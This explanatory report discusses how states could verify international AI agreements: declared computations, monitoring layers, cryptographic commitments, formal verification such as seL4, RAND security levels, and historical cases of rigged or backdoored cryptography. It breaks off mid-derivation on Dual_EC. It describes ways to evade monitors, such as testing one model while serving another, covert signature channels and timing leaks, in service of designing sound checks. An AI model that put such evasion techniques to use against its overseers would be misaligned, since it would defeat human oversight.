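# Security assurance for verifying international agreements on AI

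## What an AI agreement would need to verify

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Nuclear agreements have relied on it for decades. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals directly. An international agreement on artificial intelligence would also need verification, but in a less familiar setting. The activity to be checked takes place on specialised processors (AI chips) inside data centres, which from the outside look like large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.

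An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its *weights*. A developer sets the weights by *training* the model on large amounts of data. Running the finished model to produce answers is *inference*, and offering it to users is *deployment*. All of this takes computing power, or *compute*, and the most capable models take so much that only a few companies and states can afford them.

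### Why states would want to check each other

A state that limits its own AI while a rival carries on may end up worse off than if it had done nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper from RAND and its collaborators, gives the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers were careless. A state that takes care alone still faces the danger from everyone else's systems, and it has weakened its own industry. It might gladly accept the same limit if it could check that its rivals were keeping to it.

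This worry already affects policy. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Verification would only partly address that reluctance, because a state that believes it is well ahead might reject even a limit it could check perfectly.

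A state that only tested the AI products its rival sells would miss a lot. Baker and colleagues point out that the most worrying uses, such as a large disinformation operation or risky internal research, may never be public. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester's questions and answer them with a safer model. And a product's behaviour reveals little about how its developer trained it.

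So the checks have to cover the computing itself. In the standard terms of computer security, the *Prover* tries to show that it is complying, perhaps falsely, and the *Verifier* tries to find out whether it is. Here the Prover is a state together with its companies, and the Verifier is a rival state or an international body. In an agreement between two rivals, each would play both roles, and each would have to design checks that it could accept for itself.

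### What the checks must not reveal

That last condition is hard to meet because a serious check involves the things an AI developer guards most closely. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the Prover would declare its model weights, its training code, and the data it used in training and deployment. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the expense of training it. The code contains methods that a competitor could use in its next model. The deployment data contains whatever users typed, which will include private and commercial information and possibly official information. If foreign inspectors could read these files freely, they would in effect have the model.

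The proposed solution is equipment that takes in a lot of information but outputs very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Both sides would then depend on this equipment. The Prover needs to know that nothing else leaks, and the Verifier needs to know that the test really ran and that the result is genuine. The Verifier also needs to keep the test questions secret, since a Prover that sees them in advance can prepare a model to pass.

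Baker and colleagues expect states to be more willing to declare where their AI data centres are than what runs in them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

### How much computing the rules would cover

Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to "large-scale" activity, which they define as the amount of computing that thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. The chips can be in different places, as long as a single organisation controls them. They suggest that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since frontier development was already approaching that scale in early 2025.

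The restriction spares ordinary users and small firms, but it also leaves gaps. A specialised military model may need little computing, and so may a dangerous model that only a few people use. Coverage is approximate even within a large project. A Verifier might confirm that 90% of a model's training data met a rule but miss the other 10% because training on it took too little computing to notice.

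In a data centre with 200,000 chips, the 5,000-chip threshold is only 2.5% of the total. A Verifier that can account for the site's activity only to within 5% could therefore miss a large-scale violation. The number of chips needed for a given capability also falls over time, because chips improve and algorithms need less computing for the same result. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while states prepare defences against them.

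### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues break verification into four subgoals, each of which consists of checking one claim:

1. The computations that the Prover declared happened as it described them.
2. Those computations obeyed the rules.
3. The data centres that the Verifier knows about did nothing large-scale that the Prover left out.
4. The Prover has no large undeclared facilities, meaning data centres or groups of AI chips that it has not reported.

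If all four are true, the Prover has not used large-scale computing to break the agreement. The first two are about the honesty and content of the Prover's declarations, and the last two are about their completeness.

An agreement might allow developers to deploy a model widely only after it has passed agreed safety tests. A Prover could then declare a model, M, submit it for testing, and report that M now serves millions of users from three data centres.

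The first claim is that the model answering those users is M. The obvious fraud is substitution, where the Prover tests one model and serves a more capable one. To rule this out, the Verifier needs evidence that ties the recorded answers to M's weights. One way to get it is re-execution, which means running a declared computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. If the Prover declares that some of its chips were busy with weather forecasting, somebody has to check that too.

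An honest declaration can still describe a violation. The Prover might openly deploy M without the required approval, or retrain M after the tests and keep using the old result. For the second claim, the Verifier establishes that the version of M now in use passed the tests. The wording of the rule matters most here, because someone must decide how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one.

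Even if M passes, the three data centres may have spare chips, which the Prover could report as idle while using them to serve an untested model, N. Flawless records for M would not help the Verifier detect this. To support the third claim, the Verifier has to estimate the total computing done at each site and compare it with what the Prover declared.

The Prover could instead run N in a building inspectors don't know about or in an unreported section of a known site. Equipment in the three declared data centres would not detect this, so evidence for the fourth claim has to come from other sources, such as tracking where AI chips go after manufacture.

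A Prover that wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the chances of catching a violation were 95%, 90%, 90% and 30% for the four claims, the overall chance of catching the Prover would be roughly 30%, and raising the 95% to 99% would not change it. Baker and colleagues add that a Prover might split a violation into parts, each too small to count under any one claim. They suggest setting the threshold for each claim below the threshold for the agreement as a whole.

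Some agreements would not need all four. If one state promises to share a particular model with another, the second state mainly needs to know that the answers it receives come from that model. Claims about what a state has *not* done are harder to verify. Even verifying all four would not show whether the safety tests measure the right dangers, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate, unsolved problem.

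### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to gather the evidence. They call each one a layer because, in its full form, it would address all four claims by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips keep traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; one side may distrust the chips' suppliers |
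| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, for comparison with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters record physical quantities such as power use, to estimate total computing | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
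| Interviews | The Verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Unlike the four claims, the layers provide cumulative protection, because a violation has to escape all of them. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, it would escape all three one time in eight. That figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. A hidden flaw in a component that two layers share could defeat both at once, and Baker and colleagues say only that the layers are "largely" independent.

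They conclude that a Prover will probably be able to circumvent the three technical layers (chip features, taps and sensors) until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of open problems. Many of the devices do not yet exist. They found a plausible approach to every obstacle they identified, but they based this on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. An approach that looks plausible on paper may still fail when a skilled team attacks the finished device. The three layers that depend on people could start much sooner, though nobody can say very precisely how often they would catch a determined state.

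### Fixing a record without revealing it

In each of the technical layers, the Verifier needs the Prover's records to stay as the Prover made them, but the Prover does not want to hand them over. Cryptography has a well-established tool for this.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, with no visible relation to the first. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash quickly. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The best general method would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make.

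A *commitment* uses a hash to fix a record without showing it. Suppose the Prover used 4,096 chips for a training run and wants to put that number on file, to be opened only if a dispute arises. It could hash "4096" and give the Verifier the result. This would be a mistake, because the Verifier could hash every whole number up to a million within seconds and see which one matched. So the Prover first picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the record, and hashes the two together:

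*c* = H(*r* ‖ 4096)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The Prover gives the Verifier *c* and keeps *r* secret. Because *r* contains 256 random bits, the Verifier can't work out the number by guessing. To open the commitment later, the Prover reveals *r* and 4096, and the Verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. The Prover can't pretend that the number was 2048, because it would need a different random number that gave the same *c*.

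The method also works for large collections of records. The Prover can hash the records in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers everything (a *Merkle tree*). With a million records, it can later open any one of them by supplying about 20 other hashes, without revealing the rest.

For the deployment rule, the Prover would commit to M's weights before the tests. Equipment at the test site and in the data centres could then confirm that the weights there match the commitment. This works only if the equipment reads the weights that are actually in use. A commitment helps the Verifier because the Prover must fix its entire account before learning which parts the Verifier will examine, but it doesn't protect against a record that was false from the start.

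### The diplomatic situation in December 2026

No international AI agreement with technical verification of this kind appears to be in force. The United States and China have a channel, a dialogue and one statement of principle. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the September summit in Washington produced plans for an AI incident communication mechanism and a November dialogue, but no major breakthroughs. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

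After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions no means of checking this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The four claims above would be of limited help, because an officer's approval of a strike is a fact about the chain of command, and the software involved may run on very few chips. Sharing test practices comes closer to the deployment rule, but it doesn't oblige either side to use them.

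Britain wants to use its G20 presidency, which begins in 2027, to agree a broader "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Of the compact's four guardrails, the closest to verification is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. That would be a check on companies, and the announcement does not describe how one state could confirm what another state's data centres are doing.

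Researchers have studied that question in more depth than governments have. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and colleagues. The paper examines how to turn policy goals into checkable claims and discusses three complementary approaches to verifying them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The mechanisms vary in maturity, according to the paper, and finding arrangements that both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and involvement from public authorities and industry.

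## What high-assurance security requires

A device that reads a rival's model weights and outputs only "pass" or "fail" would attract the best attackers that either state has. Most computer security does not aim to stop such attackers. Companies install updates, block known malware and make staff confirm each login on their phones. These measures work well against criminals, who mostly want money and will move on to an easier target. A state may be willing to spend years on one particular target, using unpublished flaws. If it gets in, it will try to leave no trace, so a long run without known incidents is only weak evidence that the device is secure.

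High assurance requires defenders to argue, with evidence, that whole classes of attack cannot succeed, including attacks none of them has thought of. A list of blocked attacks is therefore not enough.

### Claim, evidence and assumptions

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of rules for protecting AI models from states, proposes keeping a model's weights in an isolated part of the data centre and physically limiting how fast data can leave it.

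If the weights fill one terabyte (8 trillion bits) and the only cable out carries at most a million bits per second, copying them would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The *claim* is that nobody can take the whole model out through this cable in less than three months. The *evidence* is this arithmetic and tests of the hardware that limits the cable's speed. Neither depends on how the attackers got in or which programs they control.

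The claim holds only if the weights have no other way out, such as a disk in somebody's pocket, somebody checks the traffic often enough to notice the copying, and the weights can't be made much smaller. Developers often store weights at lower precision to save space, and at a quarter of the size, copying them would take 23 days instead of 93. The claim also applies only to large files such as weights. At the same speed, a 256-bit encryption key would leave in under a millisecond and ten megabytes of training code in 80 seconds. A Verifier's secret test questions would be about as easy to steal as the code.

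In his lecture slides *Verification and seL4*, the computer scientist Gernot Heiser (2023) presents assurance as a chain of justifications. It starts from an unambiguous description of the desired behaviour. Someone must then justify the claims that the design meets the description, that the implementation follows the design, and that people use the system as the assumptions require. The last claim needs justifying for as long as the system is in use, because a technician could invalidate the bandwidth argument at any time by plugging in a second cable.

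### A precise specification and a small trusted core

A device could meet the requirement "the device outputs only pass or fail" and still leak information. For example, it might answer after three seconds for some models and four seconds for others. Even a correct pass or fail carries up to one bit of information, so a Verifier that could run a thousand tests of its own choosing might learn up to a thousand bits about the model. A usable specification would fix the length and timing of every answer and the number of tests, and nobody can show that a device complies until one is written.

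The next step is to shrink the system's *trusted computing base*, the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" here means that everyone depends on these parts, whether or not the parts are trustworthy. A flaw anywhere else may cause other problems, but it doesn't invalidate the security claim.

Which parts of a system belong to its trusted computing base depends on the security claim being made. Designers can often move a part out of the base by changing the data that part handles. If a device encrypts its records before storing them, the disk's software can't read them. If the device also keeps a hash of each record, it can detect any changes the disk's software makes. The disk can still lose the records, so it stays in the trusted computing base for any claim that they will be available later.

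### seL4, a kernel with a proof

Once the trusted part is small enough, developers can prove mathematically that it meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel from Australia. A kernel controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs separate from each other. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which does only this and leaves everything else to ordinary programs.

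The version of seL4 in the original proof had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was itself 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, although nearly half of that went into reusable tools. By an industry rule of thumb at the time, conventional high-level security certification of the kernel would have cost $87 million.

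The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code *refines* it. Suppose the program is in a state *s* and the specification is in a matching state *σ*. The team showed that for every step the program can take, from *s* to some *s′*, the specification allows a step from *σ* to some *σ′* that matches *s′*. Repeating this argument matches any run of the program, however long, with a run that the specification allows. The proof is too long for a person to check reliably, so a small program called a proof checker checked every step of it.

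Testing and trial use had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof effort began in earnest. The proof effort found another 144.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, later extended the proofs from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs, and to the rules on access and information flow. On configurations with the full set of proofs, one program can't change another's data, block its access to resources or read its information without authorisation. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, but in the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference.

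### What stays outside the proof

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's remaining assumptions. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it. It also relies on the hand-written assembly code, correct management of the processor's caches (small, fast memories), and about 1,200 lines of boot code that run before the kernel is ready.

The seL4 proof also assumes that devices with direct memory access are absent or behave properly. Such devices can read and write a computer's memory without going through the main processor, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. This assumption would be a problem in an AI data centre, where many devices, including network cards and AI chips, have direct memory access. Their driver software therefore needs its own verification.

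The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. If one program fills the processor's cache, the next program runs more slowly, and the two can use the delay to communicate. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that common x86 and Arm processors lacked the instructions needed to close every such channel. His group and ETH Zürich have built an experimental processor that has them, and the proof that seL4 can use them to stop timing leaks is still under way. Sison also reports that what the team has proved is not quite what a programmer would expect from seL4's reference manual, and a device designed to rely on the manual would inherit that gap.

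AI is making some of these assumptions outdated. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Their proof covers the boot code, direct memory access and several processor cores running at once. It doesn't show that one program cannot leak data to another, and such leaks would be the main concern for an inspection device.

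The work also revealed an error in the official processor model that the proof relied on. One of the 11 bugs in xv6 had gone unnoticed because xv6's developers tested the kernel only on an emulator. The kernel depended on a setting that it never switched on. The emulator started with that setting on, but it should start off according to the processor's specification.

Proofs like this one could be useful to rival states. It is 1.6 million lines long, mostly written by AI, but nobody has to read those lines or trust the AI. To understand what the main theorem means, a person has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. One state could therefore write a proof with any AI it liked, and the other could check it on its own computers, provided they agreed on the definitions and a proof checker.

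Costs are falling too. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts the AI fees for a proof on the scale of seL4's at $0.9 million to $1.8 million. A state may not want to send its security code to a foreign AI company, but small models that run on local machines can already write some of the proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project.

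### From a kernel to an AI server

There is far more to verify in an AI server than in seL4. Most AI servers run Linux, whose kernel passed 40 million lines of code in early 2025. Any one server uses only a fraction of that, since many of the lines support hardware it doesn't have. Even a tenth would be about 460 times the size of seL4, and proving that much code correct at seL4's original rate would take about 9,000 person-years. The server also runs millions of lines of AI software on top of the kernel, and it uses AI chips such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors and an unpublished design.

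AI agents may well make such proofs affordable to write. But they can't make a chip company reveal its design, and someone would still have to state precisely what all this code is supposed to do.

For now, the practical course is to keep the AI server out of the trusted computing base and rely on a small, separate device instead. A simple device on the only cable out of a room can limit what data leaves, even if an adversary controls every computer inside. This approach is useful for verifying claims about what crosses a boundary, but much less useful for verifying claims about what the chips inside computed, because the device can monitor only the data that reaches it.

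### Testing the assumptions

A proof leaves a list of assumptions about hardware, suppliers and people, and the remaining methods of high assurance mostly deal with those.

Independent evaluation comes closest to proving that a product is secure. Under the *Common Criteria*, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, the manufacturer states what its product protects against. A licensed laboratory then examines the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. The scheme has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, and each adds requirements to the one before.

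| Level | Official name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its description and looks for publicly known flaws |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | It examines the basic design and the developer's own tests |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | It demands fuller tests and checks the security of the development site |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | It examines the detailed design and source code |
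| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a structured notation, and the laboratory simulates stronger attackers |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer supplies a mathematical model of the security rules, and the laboratory simulates highly capable attackers |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer proves that the high-level design matches the specification, and the laboratory repeats all the tests |

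A Common Criteria assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, so a product can earn a high level for a very modest security claim. Even EAL7, the highest level, doesn't require a proof about the code itself, which the seL4 team produced. The scheme would also give rival states few certificates they both accept, because its members generally have to recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2, and China is not a member.

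*Redundancy* guards against a flaw that everyone missed. Where a link connects two sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that an attacker must break both. As with the six layers of evidence, the benefit depends on the flaws being independent, which is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, because people find the same parts of a problem hard.

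Adding devices can also weaken security. Although two encryption devices in series protect a secret better than one, a second sensor that reads the secret adds another place where it could leak.

*Supply-chain control* supports the assumption that the hardware matches its design. The draft standard calls for approved lists of manufacturers, checks for counterfeit parts, physical inspection, and screening of the people who develop components. These measures make it harder to insert a hardware trojan (a malicious change hidden in a chip), though a careful attacker might still succeed.

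*Vetting* deals with staff who could bypass all the other security measures. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with baseline checks for the lowest and interviews and intensive monitoring for the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can get to government security clearance, and leave open whether it would be enough.

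Attempted break-ins by hired testers are the best way to find assumptions that nobody wrote down. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI using a competitor's AI. One such success refutes a claim of security, while a failed attempt shows only that the testers didn't find a way in with the skills and time they had.

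### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

"Secure against a state" is still too vague, because states don't put the same effort into every operation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, offers a finer scale of five attacker classes, called operational capacities (OC), each with a matching security level (SL).

| Attacker class | Who it describes | Comparable effort | Matching level |
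|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
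| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 experts ahead of published knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND's lower security levels require that a system can probably stop attackers of the matching class, while the top level requires only that it could "plausibly" stop them. Verification equipment for an agreement between the United States and China would have to withstand attackers in the top class, OC5, since both countries have agencies in that class and each would have good reason to make attacking the equipment a top priority.

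RAND designed the levels around preventing theft. Verification also needs *integrity*, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the equipment, the records or the model. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden backdoors in AI models, proposes a parallel set of protections, with tiers corresponding to SL4 and SL5. A system could do well on one scale and badly on the other. For example, the bandwidth limit slows down a thief but doesn't stop an intruder from changing a record.

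### How near AI companies are to SL5

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt to describe what SL5 would take. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and people with government experience. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The aim is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

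An SL5 network would have no connection to the outside world. The model weights would sit in *Weight Enclaves*, which run only tested and cryptographically signed code. The buildings would follow US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. Staff could move large files between enclaves only on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

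Today's AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to protect its own memory even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and the security features of commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attack. Changing a chip design takes years. The draft also lists problems that money alone may not solve, including securing long-distance links against attack by a state and reliably detecting malicious content in training data.

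The leading companies are well short of this. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of undisclosed flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

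An attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, according to a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI cited in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025). That is about the budget of OC2, although disabling a site is easier than stealing from it undetected.

AI companies have begun hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), but they probably won't reach SL5 by themselves. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They gave self-regulation a low rating for security. They thought only standards that the government enforces, with inspections and its own attempted break-ins, were strong enough to defend against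 states. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, likewise argue that the government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility.

This weakness reduces the risk that a leaky inspection device adds, because a rival that can already steal a company's weights gains less from the device. But a third state could also break into a poorly protected site and alter its records, making an honest Prover look guilty.

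### Secure against the owner and the inspector

Even a site that fully met SL5 would not be ready for verification, because the standard relies on the owner being honest. The owner's security chief approves the building, and its managers vet the staff and decide which code to sign. In a verification scheme, the owner is the Prover, who may be cheating. The rule that nobody enters a protected room alone does not help the Verifier if both people who enter work for the Prover. Chips that can't withstand physical attack are also a serious problem, since the Prover can take them to its own laboratory.

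The Verifier is also a possible attacker. Its device would sit close to the model weights, inside a building that its spies might otherwise find very hard to enter. The Prover has to assume that the device may contain a hidden way to send the weights to the Verifier.

Measures that protect one side tend to expose the other. If the Verifier seals the device so that the Prover can't tamper with it, the Prover can't check it for a hidden transmitter. If the Prover is allowed to take the device apart, the Prover can learn how to fool it and perhaps extract the secret test questions.

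The Prover will want to read everything that leaves its site, so the device can't encrypt its reports. It can instead sign them by attaching a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key could have produced. The Verifier then knows that the reports are genuine.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, found a flaw in this solution in 1978. The United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Devices at the silos would send signed messages. Simmons realised that many signature methods allow more than one valid signature for the same message, and that a device could hide information in its choice among them. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos. Designers can prevent this particular leak by using a signature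 method that allows only one valid signature for each message, but they have to know that they need one.

Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices. They also call for publishing the designs of chip security features and for using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Small size helps here, as it did with seL4, because each side has to examine everything it relies on.

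Joint control of a device makes its security flaws slower to fix. The owner of an ordinary site can fix a newly discovered flaw within hours. In a shared device, any update could contain a backdoor, so both sides would need to examine it before installing it, and the flaw would stay open until then. A state that finds a flaw may also prefer to exploit it secretly rather than report it.

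## Judging an attacker whose abilities are secret

The experts in OC5, RAND's top class of attacker, are ahead of published knowledge. People designing equipment to withstand them want to know how far ahead they are and in which fields, but the agencies that employ them don't publish this. Outsiders have to estimate it from old cases that have come to light, tests, and limits that apply to every attacker.

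### Five cases that came to light

*Open research* is work that people do without access to classified information and publish for anyone to check. Two delays matter in each case below: how long open researchers took to find what an agency already knew, and how long the public took to learn that the agency had known it.

| Case | Secret knowledge | Open discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1970–1974, GCHQ | 1976–1977 | 1997 |
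| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974, IBM and the NSA | 1988–1990 | 1994 |
| Crypto AG's rigged machines | From 1967, American agencies, later with West Germany | Suspicions only | 2020 |
| Dual_EC's back door | Probably by 2004, the NSA | 2007 | 2013 |
| NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption | Before 2013, start date unclear | None | 2013 |

**Public-key cryptography.** Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a matching private key that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea in 1970. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics independently found the same methods within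 about four years, and one of them, RSA, became a foundation of internet security.

GCHQ revealed only in December 1997 that it had invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis's original papers came out in March 2016, when Henry Baker (2016) sent the links to a mailing list in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*. The official accounts are also unreliable on details. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, which other accounts credit to Cocks.

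A researcher who relied on the open literature in 1975 would have been wrong about what was possible. But GCHQ did little with its lead. It concluded that Cocks's method was too expensive to use, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (1998) argues that the agency never understood what it had. Military keys travel down a chain of command, so soldiers rarely need to communicate securely with strangers. The idea of a digital signature also didn't occur to the British inventors. An intelligence agency can therefore be secretly ahead of public researchers in mathematics but behind them in applying it.

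**Differential cryptanalysis.** The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. It scrambles data in 16 rounds. Each round combines the data with part of the secret key and looks up the result in tables called S-boxes.

Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages. DES combines data with the key by XOR, an operation (written ⊕) that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *a* and *b* are the two messages and *k* is the key, then:

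(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out of the difference between two inputs to an S-box, so the attacker knows that difference without knowing the key. A lopsided S-box turns it into one particular output difference more often than chance. For one input difference, a DES S-box gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker can eventually work out parts of the key by following the most likely differences from round to round.

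In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir used that technique to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. It was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but the full cipher has 16. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that his team at IBM knew the technique by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. Even an improved attack on the full cipher needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's own machine.

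IBM had stayed silent after discussions with America's National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing the design criteria would have revealed the technique. The criteria made the S-boxes stronger, but because they were unexplained, many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Their distrust of the NSA had some basis. A short key mostly helps whoever has the most computing power, and according to an article in the digital library SolarSPELL, the agency tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, although it also helped to strengthen the S-boxes.

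**Crypto AG**, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on an internal CIA history to show that the CIA and the West German intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970. The company had already released a machine in 1967, the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The machine's output looked like an endless random stream, but it repeated often enough for the NSA to break it. The company sold secure models to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest. At times in the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA continued until 2018.

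People repeatedly suspected Crypto, but nobody proved the suspicions. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and Swiss federal police then investigated the company but couldn't establish who owned it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the parliamentary oversight committee GPDel, found that Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993. The service didn't tell the responsible ministers. Apart from its successive heads, at most two of its employees knew, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial translation with commentary.

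The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company had ties to the West. A state offered shared verification equipment can also refuse it on suspicion alone.

**Dual_EC.** Computers make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a computer's random numbers can often work out its keys. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating random numbers. According to a timeline in Niederhagen's *Dual EC*, the method first appeared in a draft American standard in June 2004. NIST, the US standards agency, approved it two years later.

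The method used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical set with its own rule for adding points. From a secret internal number *s*, the generator computed *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next internal number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. They could take the output and multiply it by *e*:

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

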